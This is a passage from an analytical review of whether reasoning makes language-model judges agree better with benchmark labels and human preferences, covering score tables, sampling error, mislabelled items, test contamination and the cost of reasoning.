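| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 → 80.9 | 59.2 → 61.6 | 9.49 → 14.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 60.7 → 63.7 | 5.72 → 5.21 |
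| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 → 84.8 | 58.5 → 60.3 | 2.94 → 14.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5 → 83.6 | 51.8 → 56.9 | 7.35 → 14.77 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because the responses fully meet 555 of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%, higher than all but one of the accuracies in the table. Macro-F1 is more useful because it gives the three labels equal weight, so a judge that misses most of the failures can't score well. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models, by 1.8 to 5.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest gain in macro-F1, but its accuracy fell, which suggests that it became better at the rarer labels but got more of the easy "yes" cases wrong.

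Reasoning also made three of the four judges less consistent. The last column gives the percentage of constraints on which a judge changed its verdict at least once in five runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning raised this percentage from about 3% to 14%.

The evidence suggests that reasoning helps judges check constraints that can be counted, although Qwen3-8B's large gain rests on 60 items and the IFEval gain may come partly from judge training. It is still unclear whether reasoning helps with constraints such as tone. Wen and colleagues found that judges did better on Numerical and Format constraints than on Style and Situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. However, their scores with thinking on and off combine all the constraint types. Lee and colleagues' scores in the table do the same, and only 51 of their 653 constraints concern style. Reasoning could therefore make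 judges better at checking counts but no better, or even worse, at judging tone, and the combined scores would not show it.

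## Does reasoning bring judges closer to human preference?

No script can check whether a message to an annoyed customer sounds warm, so tests of qualities like warmth use human labels. People often disagree, which limits how well any judge can score.

### How far people agree

Each label in the human-preference half of PPE is a single vote by the person who wrote the prompt. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons so that 20 popular models appeared about equally often, removed personal details and harmful conversations, and kept about a third of the comparisons. They favoured models that had already been through RLHF, expecting their replies to be harder to judge. With only one vote per pair, the benchmark can't measure whether a second person would have voted the same way.

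HelpSteer3, a dataset from Nvidia, contains comments from up to three people on each answer. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn these comments into yes-or-no points, such as whether a piece of code is readable. It kept a point only if every other annotator of that answer had made a similar one, and only about 100,000 of 1.2 million points survived its filters. The annotators didn't necessarily contradict each other, since they may have noticed different things. For a test set called PrincipleBench, *RLBFF* kept only labels on which all three annotators agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the questions on which people differ.

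Agreement rates like the 66% and 63% that Zeng and colleagues cite for two older preference datasets put a ceiling on accuracy, because the best a judge can do is always pick the more popular answer. Suppose that on every pair a share m of people prefer the popular answer. Two people then agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²

which equals 0.66 when m is about 0.78, so a perfect judge would match 78% of votes. But if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 66% agreement means that 32% of pairs are unanimous, and a perfect judge would match only 66% of votes. The ceiling therefore lies between 66% and 78%, or between 63% and 75% at the lower agreement rate. This is only a rough guide to PPE, which uses different prompts and leaves out ties. Agreement tends to be higher without ties, so PPE's ceiling may be higher too.

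An agreement score in the low seventies can match or beat what most people would manage. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants chose the better argument in pairs drawn from a pool of 50, and a language model matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs. When one participant was left out at a time, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as well as that participant did in 84.1% of cases.

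### Chatbot Arena votes

Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced DeepSeek-GRM in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). This judge writes criteria for each prompt, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. They trained it with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts. It writes much less than DeepSeek-R1, so it falls between a standard judge and a reasoning judge. The table combines their results with those of Frick and colleagues.

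| Judge | Kind | Match with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Several language models combined | Standard | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Scalar | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Standard | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, best of its voting methods | Writes criteria and criticism | 67.2 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Scalar | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one verdict | Writes criteria and criticism | 64.7 |
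| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 56.6 |

The best scores are close together and already within the rough ceiling, so reasoning may have little room to improve them. Vote noise probably explains part of the remaining error. The combined judge disagreed with nearly a third of votes, yet it ranked the 20 models almost exactly as users did, with a rank correlation of 0.965 (1 would be a perfect match). But averaging over many votes can also hide the judge's own mistakes, so not all of the disagreements are noise.

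DeepSeek-BTRM, a scalar model, shares a base model and much of its preference data with DeepSeek-GRM. It scores 3.6 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM on the human votes and 6.9 higher on PPE's checkable answers, but 11.1 lower on RMB. Part of its lead may come from finer scores, because DeepSeek-GRM gives whole numbers and two answers can easily tie. But adding up DeepSeek-GRM's scores from 32 attempts raised its accuracy on the votes only to 65.3%. Using a second model trained to discard the weaker attempts raised it to 67.2%.

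Writing criteria raised DeepSeek-GRM's score on the votes from 62.8% to 64.7%, a gain of 1.9 points, and its score on the checkable answers by 1.6 points. These effects are small, but they don't fit the idea that written analysis helps only when a question has an objectively right answer.

None of the judges in the table reasons at length. The closest evidence on how matched judges compare with and without long reasoning comes from PandaLM, where *Reward Reasoning Model* found gains of two to three points in agreement with human labels.

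### DeepSeek-R1 as a general judge

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, but on 300 RewardBench items instead of the PPE votes.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 300 items | 97.1 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 236B | 96.5 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

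Their conclusion that long reasoning doesn't significantly improve a general judge puts too much weight on the average, because R1 falls behind mainly on Safety, where the labels follow a rule about refusals. On the other three splits, R1 averages 88.8%, compared with 85.4% for the 27B judge and 84.4% for the 236B one. Unlike the other two, R1 also wasn't trained as a judge.

Its Chat score is weak evidence about human preference. If the sample kept RewardBench's proportions, it had about 36 Chat pairs, so changing one verdict would move the score by nearly three points.

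During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM's judgments lengthened most on the Reasoning split, hardly grew on Chat and became slightly shorter on Safety. The reward did not take length into account, so longer judgments were apparently useful mainly for mathematics and code.

### Taste, with correctness held equal

Even when people vote on chat answers, their choice may depend on a factual error. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such differences from their WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative and functional texts, including poems, film scripts, advertisements and apology letters. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

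Eleven annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A 2 meant the text was competent but predictable, and a 3 meant it was original enough to publish. The benchmark included a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. Human disagreement should therefore limit accuracy less here than on pairs labeled by a single vote.

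Averaged over models and both languages, scalar reward models score 52.7% and general language models 53.9%. The three RM-R1 judges average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. The headline comparison gives 81.8% for "generative reward models", which here means RM-R1, but that is the English score of the best of the three judges.

The paper also finds no advantage for general models that reason, but it counts DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason before answering, as standard models. The next table moves them to the reasoning group.

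| Judges | English, average (range) | Chinese, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models (4) | 52.3 (46.8–62.6) | 53.1 (51.2–55.6) |
| General models that reason (8) | 56.6 (48.1–65.7) | 52.4 (42.0–62.7) |
| Other general models (6) | 54.0 (46.4–68.7) | 51.3 (45.5–62.5) |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version, 7B | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version, 14B | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, Instruct version, 7B | 81.8 | 73.3 |

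The correction changes little. General models that reason lead the other six by 2.6 points in English and 1.1 in Chinese, far less than the spread within either group. Some of those six can also reason, and the paper doesn't report whether they did. The best general model in English was Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length.

Both 7B versions of RM-R1 reason before giving a verdict, but their English scores are 25 points apart, so reasoning alone can't explain the 81.8%. The two versions had different starting models and training. The Instruct version also did better on RM-Bench Chat and RMB, though by much smaller margins.

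The 7B judge's 16-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro needs to be confirmed on another test. The paper's protocol doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders, so a tendency to choose the first or second text could have raised or lowered any language model's score. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, and random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in ten thousand attempts. The model may tend to choose writing that the annotators disliked, but position bias could also explain the score.

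The benchmark has other weaknesses:

- Two of the four scalar models have almost identical English results in every genre, which suggests a copying error.
- The lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so length can't match closely in every pair.
- Some genres are tiny. The percentages imply 23 pairs of English scripts and 11 of Chinese poems, so swings between genres mean little.

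### Rating translations and summaries

In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning and standard models as raters of single texts. For translation, the judge listed the errors in each sentence and graded how serious they were. For summaries of news articles, it scored coherence, consistency with the article, relevance and fluency. The researchers then measured how closely the scores followed human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

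| Pair, standard → reasoning | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (Eval4NLP) | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 0.399 → 0.351 | 0.630 → 0.583 | 0.490 → 0.364 | 0.394 → 0.398 | 0.512 → 0.441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled | 0.375 → 0.315 | 0.624 → 0.556 | 0.590 → 0.421 | 0.420 → 0.365 | 0.522 → 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → R1 distilled | 0.393 → 0.355 | 0.619 → 0.564 | 0.521 → 0.388 | 0.390 → 0.338 | 0.519 → 0.465 |
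| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled | 0.228 → 0.174 | 0.488 → 0.368 | 0.476 → 0.310 | 0.335 → 0.325 | 0.421 → 0.410 |
| GPT-4o-mini → o3-mini, high effort | 0.346 → 0.337 | 0.634 → 0.644 | 0.410 → 0.577 | 0.435 → 0.421 | 0.487 → 0.568 |

(The translation columns use Pearson correlation and the summary columns use Kendall correlation, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

In the R1 family, the reasoning model did worse in 19 of 20 comparisons. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini on two of the three language pairs, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar those two models are. Comparing o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort avoids that problem. High effort raised its correlation from 0.471 to 0.577 on English–German and from 0.491 to 0.568 on Chinese–English, while both summary scores stayed almost the same.

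Finding errors in a translation partly involves checking, so extra reasoning plausibly helps there. The summary results hint at a similar pattern, though it depends heavily on the model. On consistency (whether the article supports the summary), the reasoning model did better in only two of the five pairs. R1 scored 0.565 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.331, but o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4o-mini. On relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters), the reasoning model did worse in all five pairs.

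Extra reasoning can make a judgment worse, because a judge that keeps looking for faults may give small ones too much weight. In one reasoning trace, R1 found two minor problems of wording and structure in a German translation, then treated them as more serious than they were.

Reasoning made little difference in ranking whole translation systems. Accuracy changed by less than one point in four of the five pairs and fell by 2.4 points in the other. Larionov and colleagues didn't test hybrid models, so differences in training may explain some of the gaps between individual ratings.

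### Does written reasoning narrow a judge's verdicts?

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The two answers tie at 4 if we use the most likely score, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6, so the first answer wins if we use those.

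*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that when a judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, it often puts most of the probability on one score. The average then moves close to the most likely score and no longer adds information. Removing the reasoning spread the probability more widely and often improved performance, especially when the average was used as the final score. These judges were prompted to reason, so the effect may differ in models trained to reason at length.

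A narrow spread matters more when people are divided. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares a story by GPT-5 with one by GPT-4o. All five language-model judges preferred GPT-5's story on every measure, but only two of seven people preferred it overall. The researchers picked this pair as an extreme case, and they studied how reasoning affects the writer rather than the judge. Still, the pair shows that agreement among judges doesn't imply agreement among people.

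Using the probability of each verdict as well as the verdict itself may not improve accuracy much on pairwise votes. When Liu, Wang and colleagues did this with a standard judge, its accuracy on the Arena votes rose from 63.8% to 64.6%.

### Nothing to add, or no training in taste?

Reasoning may not help with matters of taste, because there is no hidden step to work out. This would explain why o3-mini's summary scores are flat, why DeepSeek-GRM did not write more about Chat during training, and why general reasoning models have only a small lead on WritingPreferenceBench.

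Alternatively, models may not have learned to reason about taste, since much of their reasoning training used problems with checkable answers. This would better explain why the R1 models are worse at rating texts than their standard counterparts. If reasoning added nothing, they should have done about as well. Training on mathematics can also affect how a judge handles conversation. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added mathematics pairs to DeepSeek-GRM's training data, Chat accuracy fell by 2.0 points at 27B and 4.2 at 16B, although Chat Hard improved by 7.9 and 10.9.

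The gap between the two 7B versions of RM-R1 also supports the training explanation, because it suggests that a judge can learn much of what the WritingPreferenceBench annotators valued. But the gap doesn't show that the judge has to reason to do so. Training the Instruct version's base model to give only verdicts on the same pairs would show how much of the 81.8% depends on reasoning.

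## Are the flat results real, or limits of the tests?

Reasoning may have improved the verdicts even where scores stayed flat, though both explanations for the weak results on taste assume it didn't. A split's score can miss an improvement if the standard judge was already close to a perfect score, if there are too few items to detect a small gain, if some labels are wrong, or if the models' training data included the test material.

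### How much room was there to improve?

The 4B Qwen3 judge couldn't have gained more than 4.89 points on RewardBench Chat, because it was already right 95.11% of the time without reasoning. Relative error reduction allows for this by giving the share of the standard judge's errors that disappears:

relative error reduction = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (100 − accuracy without)

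For Chat at 4B, this is 0.98 / 4.89, or 20%. The same calculation for the other scores in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gives:

| Split | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 53% | 48% | 20% |
| Chat Hard | 4% | 25% | 47% |
| Safety | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Reasoning | 39% | 62% | 83% |

Reasoning appears to help on Chat after all, when measured by the share of errors it removes. At 1.7B, it removed almost half the Chat errors, nearly twice the share it removed on Chat Hard. At 0.6B, it removed a larger share on Chat than on the Reasoning split.

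Two parts of the usual summary still hold after the correction. The Reasoning split has the largest reduction at 1.7B and 4B, and the two smaller models gain nothing on Safety.

A ceiling doesn't fully explain why the Chat figure falls to 20% at 4B, since the calculation already allows for the smaller number of errors. The remaining errors may be harder to fix, or some may not be errors. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from a net change of only seven verdicts.

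### Could a gain hide in sampling error?

Suppose reasoning corrects b of a judge's verdicts on n items and makes c others wrong. Each item then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which in this case comes to:

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose reasoning corrects 12 verdicts and spoils 8 on a hypothetical split with 358 pairs, the size of RewardBench Chat. The gain is 4/358, or 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from −1.3 to 3.6. A fair coin tossed 20 times would give a result at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. If verdicts kept changing at the same rate, a gain of 1.1 points would need about 1,700 pairs to reach the usual threshold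 for significance, and about 3,500 to have an 80% chance of reaching it.

The real Chat result is no clearer. Fewer than 5% of the 4B judge's 716 verdicts changed, so the net gain of seven might come from 20 corrected verdicts and 13 newly wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, the interval for the gain would run from −0.6 to 2.5 points, or from 12% more errors to 52% fewer. The true interval is probably wider, because the judge saw each of 358 pairs twice. These data therefore don't show whether the 4B judge's 20% reduction in errors really differs from the 1.7B judge's 48%.

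Most papers report accuracies without b and c. Readers then have to combine the two judges' separate standard errors, which ignores that both judges tend to get the same items wrong. In the hypothetical case, with a standard judge at 95%, combining them this way would raise the standard error from 1.25 to 1.5 points.

RM-Bench Chat is harder to read because each of its 129 prompts produces nine comparisons. That makes 1,161 comparisons, but they aren't independent. All nine for a prompt turn on the same planted error, and each version of the correct answer appears in three of them. A judge that doesn't know the relevant fact may miss the error every time. (Style can work the other way, since a taste for formatting helps on the Easy comparisons and hurts on the Hard ones.)

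Suppose reasoning changes a fifth of the verdicts. If the comparisons were independent, a gain of about 2.6 points would be statistically significant. If all nine verdicts for a prompt always changed together, the test would effectively have only 129 items, and the gain would have to reach 7.7 points to be significant.

Miller's results suggest a rough estimate between those limits. On MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages, accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The same factor would put the threshold for RM-Bench Chat at about 4.8 points. The estimate is rough because Miller's figure is for one model's score, not the difference between two models' scores.

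The two versions of RM-R1 differ on RM-Bench Chat by 1.1 to 3.8 points, so chance could explain each difference. The same version scores lower at all three model sizes, but this is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because all three comparisons use the same 129 prompts.

These problems are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites earlier work showing that ordinary language test sets are too small for many of the effects that papers call significant.

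### Wrong and disputed labels

A larger sample doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad labels in RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three tests of mathematics and science. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items and estimated each model's general ability, θ. For each item, they then fitted a curve for the probability that a model agrees with the label:

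P(agree) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the floor set by guessing. (These b and c are unrelated to the counts of changed verdicts above.) The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able model agrees with the label. Land and Bikel fitted every item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged an item if the second curve fitted better, which happens when stronger models are less likely to agree with the label.

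Land and Bikel flagged 874 items. After reading other models' arguments for and against each label, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of these items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Land and Bikel also checked the most strongly flagged items by hand. The percentages below are based on every item they tested. Their published percentages are slightly higher because their figures exclude items on which all the models agreed.

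| Split | Items | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 280 | 26 | 9.3% |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 443 | 41 | 9.3% |
| RewardBench Safety | 583 | 15 | 2.6% |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 1,346 | 4 | 0.3% |
| RM-Bench Chat, Easy | 375 | 43 | 11.5% |
| RM-Bench Chat, Normal | 371 | 44 | 11.9% |
| RM-Bench Chat, Hard | 360 | 112 | 31.1% |
| RM-Bench Code | 1,830 | 196 | 10.7% |
| RM-Bench Math | 4,217 | 76 | 1.8% |
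| RM-Bench Safety | 3,171 | 125 | 3.9% |
| JudgeBench Knowledge | 102 | 14 | 13.7% |
| JudgeBench Reasoning, Math and Coding | 147 | 7 | 4.8% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following | 112 | 23 | 20.5% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 380 | 37 | 9.7% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 407 | 42 | 10.3% |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 149 | 13 | 8.7% |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | 337 | 24 | 7.1% |

Doubtful labels are far more common in RewardBench's two chat splits than in its Reasoning split. One Chat prompt asks the model to play a climber on the summit of Everest. The answer labelled better opens by saying that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected one plays the part. The first answer got the better label because it came from the model with the higher overall win rate. In Chat Hard, the preferred answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan says that women are expected to lead meetings.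 An earlier GPT-4 judge had rated that answer higher.

Verifiable splits have bad labels too. RM-Bench labels a JavaScript function correct even though it returns only the second of the two counts it should return, because the unit tests missed the bug. A JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curve. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but the answer key JudgeBench inherited gives 198.7. One response matches the key and the other gives 202.7. A judge that solves the problem correctly will find both responses wrong, so its solution won't help it pick the one labelled correct.

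If a share e of the labels in a two-answer test is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the judge's own mistakes, then:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − e

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

With 9.3% of labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 90.7%, and a true gain of 5 points would show up as about 4. Errors at this rate can't make a large gain look flat on their own. They also can't fully explain the usual pattern, because RM-Bench Code and Precise Instruction Following have many flagged labels and still show sizeable gains.

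But the flagged errors are related to the judge's mistakes. Land and Bikel flagged items where stronger models disagree with the label, so a judge that improves may lose points on them. The 4B Qwen3 judge scored 96.09% on RewardBench Chat with reasoning, which is about 14 errors in 358 pairs, so it must have agreed with the label on many of the 26 flagged pairs. If it improved and rejected three or four more of those labels, it would lose about as much accuracy as reasoning appeared to gain. As judges improve, more of their remaining errors may be on items with bad labels. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors on one image collection were on items flagged as mislabelled.

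Some of the flags behind the 31% figure for RM-Bench Chat at the Hard level reflect disagreement with the benchmark's rule for choosing the better answer, rather than mistakes in applying it. The preferred answer at that level is always the shorter or plainer one, and it is sometimes too short to be useful, as when a user asks for a program and the "correct" answer only restates the task in a sentence. In other cases, a terse but accurate answer competes with a fuller one that contains a small planted mistake. RM-Bench is designed to favor the terse answer, while Land and Bikel told models to consider helpfulness and level of detail as well as accuracy.

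Even so, the flagged comparisons limit what a Chat score can show. Across the three levels, 18% of the comparisons are in doubt. If all those labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 82%, and ReasonGRM, the best Chat judge described so far, already scores roughly that.

Land and Bikel present their flags as items to review, not as corrections. The method can go wrong when strong models share a mistake. For example, it flagged six of 165 GPQA questions whose answers independent experts had confirmed. The problem is worse in preference splits, since strong models may share tastes that people don't. Auditing models also disagree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) checked 450 suspicious pairs from the test set of HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro found errors in 191, at least two of three auditing models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

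### Have the models seen the test?

Training on test material could make a result look flat by raising the standard judge's score, leaving less room for reasoning to improve it. It could also make a scalar model look as good as a reasoning judge. Lambert and colleagues warned of this risk when they released RewardBench, because developers sometimes train on the public datasets it draws from.

That overlap was widespread. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, searched for RewardBench prompts that share a run of more than seven words with prompts in common training sets. They found 800 in Preference 700K, 381 in Nectar and 673 in the first version of their own 80,000-pair dataset. Many of the matches in their dataset came from Magpie Ultra, a set of prompts and answers generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the matching prompts.

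When the models were retrained without the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, the 8B model's RewardBench average rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the 27B model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. However, the Chat score fell by 1.1 points for the 8B model, and the Chat Hard score fell by 1.5 points for the 27B model, although *Skywork-Reward* describes Chat as the only category that didn't improve.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The cleaned dataset still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, although removing those pairs as well left the scores virtually unchanged. The removed pairs also came from the part of the data in which *RM-R1* later found a stray marker in every rejected answer, so removing them may have helped for a reason unrelated to overlap. Matching prompts also don't mean that the training data included the benchmark's answers and labels.

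Land and Bikel found a more worrying sign in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that scores highly on RewardBench 2. On preference benchmarks, it agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. A model that judged answers on their merits would be unlikely to agree with so many doubtful labels. Skywork's developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with these benchmarks, or tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data isn't public.

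About 10% of RewardBench 2's items are flagged, so a 40-point difference in agreement on them would change the overall score by roughly four points. That would explain only part of the model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on Focus, but could explain most of its lead on Precise Instruction Following. It also weakens this model's value as evidence that scalar models have caught up with reasoning judges.

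Exposure to the test items during training matters less when a hybrid model is compared with reasoning on and off, because both modes use the same weights. Memorised answers would still raise both scores and leave less room for reasoning to improve them.

### What item-level records add

Saturation has a similar effect to a ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores approach the highest level that models reach in practice and no longer reliably separate the best models. Stanford's AIMS lab keeps a public collection of item-by-item model results, the *Measurement Data Bank*. Its *RewardBench* entry, which covers 2,733 items and 118 models or other systems, marks the benchmark as saturated. The entry doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether AIMS applied the same criteria. The *BiGGen-Bench* entry marks that benchmark, on which a judge grades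 answers against rubrics, as not saturated.

A single score for the whole suite hides large differences between splits. Land and Bikel removed items on which every generative model gave the same answer, since these can't show a gain for any model like those in the panel, along with a few ties and invalid results. This removed 30% of the RewardBench Chat pairs and 32% of Safety, but 17% of Reasoning and 7% of Chat Hard. Once the flagged items are also removed, only 170 of the 280 Chat pairs remain, compared with 1,116 of 1,346 in Reasoning.

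Item-level records would let anyone calculate b and c for two judges, account for repeated prompts, and check whether a gain changes after removing the doubtful labels. Land and Bikel have released their models' verdicts as well. If a collection includes the same model with reasoning on and off, much of this work needs no new tests.

### Which flat results survive?

Safety is the strongest case for a flat result being real. The 1.7B Qwen3 judge had ample room to improve, RewardBench has 740 Safety pairs, and few of the labels are in doubt. Even if reasoning changed a fifth of the verdicts, the data would rule out a gain much above 3.3 points, or about an eighth of the judge's errors. Training exposure probably doesn't explain the result, because a judge that had memorized the answers wouldn't get 28% of them wrong. The 4B judge did gain 3.5 points, but Qwen3-8B lost 4 on RewardBench 2, and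 the separately trained judges showed both gains and losses. Reasoning alone seems to be a poor way to work out a benchmark's rule about refusals.

The flat Chat result at 4B is inconclusive. There were too few errors left to fix, the uncertainty interval includes both a loss and a substantial improvement, and the number of doubtful labels is several times the net change in verdicts. The RM-Bench Chat result is also inconclusive, because differences of a few points are within sampling error and a good judge may already be close to the highest score the labels allow.

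The question remains open for human votes. Writing out criteria raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE's votes by 1.9 points. With about 16,000 pairs, the standard error would be around 0.4 points even if a fifth of the verdicts changed, so the gain is small but probably not due to chance. It may also be more substantial than it looks, because disagreement between voters may limit how accurate a judge can be. If the limit is 78%, the gain is an eighth of the available improvement, and if it is 70%, the gain is about a quarter. But DeepSeek-GRM doesn't reason at length, so this result is weak evidence about judges that do.

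A useful first step would be to run several hybrid models on the PPE votes with reasoning on and off, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Single votes are noisy, but the set is large enough to offset much of the noise. If 78% of people prefer the more popular answer in a typical pair, a judge that became 4 points better at picking that answer would agree with the votes about 2.2 points more often, a gain several times the likely standard error.

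Settling the question would take new data. About 3,000 pairs of answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain if reasoning changed 15% of verdicts. The prompts should be newer than the models' training data, and each should appear only once. At least five people should vote on each pair to separate clear preferences from near ties, and fact-checkers should mark any pair in which one answer contains an error. Each judge should run several times, since Miller shows that averaging repeated answers can reduce sampling error. Adding two judges trained on the same data, one to reason and one to give its verdict directly, would show whether any gain depends on the hybrid design.

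The most informative pairs would be those with no factual error and a clear human majority for one answer. If reasoning still didn't improve accuracy on those pairs, neither bad labels nor human disagreement could easily explain the flat result.

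## When is a reasoning judge worth its cost?

Reasoning can make a judge more accurate, but it also makes each verdict more expensive. *Reasoning Is Not Free*, a 2026 conference paper from the University of California, Irvine, measures both effects by running three Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the judge still writes a short explanation before its verdict. The cost ratio is the number of tokens the judge uses with reasoning divided by the number it uses without.

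| Qwen3 judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.04 | 78.35 | +8.31 | 19.1 |
| 4B | 81.96 | 86.50 | +4.54 | 6.3 |
| 8B | 82.20 | 87.86 | +5.66 | 6.4 |

For each additional correct verdict, reasoning used as many extra tokens as about 217 standard verdicts at 1.7B, 116 at 4B and 95 at 8B. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports much lower ratios, 1.5 to 2.5 times, probably because it counts all computation. That includes reading the prompt and both answers, which takes the same work in either mode and so lowers the ratio.

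For the smallest judge, switching to a larger model works better than turning on reasoning. The 4B judge without reasoning is more accurate than the 1.7B judge with it. It should also use much less computation, since each token takes only about 2.4 times as much and reasoning generates many more tokens. From 4B up, reasoning helps more than a larger model does. Turning on reasoning at 4B adds 4.54 points, while moving from 4B to 8B without reasoning adds only 0.24.

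The paper concludes that reasoning helps larger judges less because their standard verdicts are already better. Consistent with this, the gain from reasoning dropped after 1.7B, but the 8B judge gained slightly more than the 4B one.

### Which domains repay the cost

On all three benchmarks, reasoning gives the largest gains for the money in mathematics and coding. It helps little on safety and knowledge and sometimes hurts, and a written rubric can be a cheaper way to improve judging on safety. The chat result is harder to use because the study merges RewardBench's Chat and Chat Hard splits into one category of 814 pairs, and reasoning had very different effects on those two splits in the earlier Qwen3 comparison.

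One of the paper's examples, a JudgeBench problem, shows how the extra tokens can help. The task is to count how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven numbers in that range are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the count is 7 + 1 = 8. The standard judge preferred a solution that miscounted the contribution of 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and caught the mistake.

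Reasoning changed a correct verdict to a wrong one on a medical question about testing vibration sense. The standard judge picked the response labelled correct, which chose option D, partly because that response committed to a single answer. With reasoning, the judge concluded that the answer was option I, a 128 Hz tuning fork, and picked the other response. The paper attributes such failures to reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning judge answered the question itself and got it wrong, while the standard judge was right for a reason that had little to do with medicine.

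In a third example, one answer attributes Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning, so reasoning did not improve the verdict.

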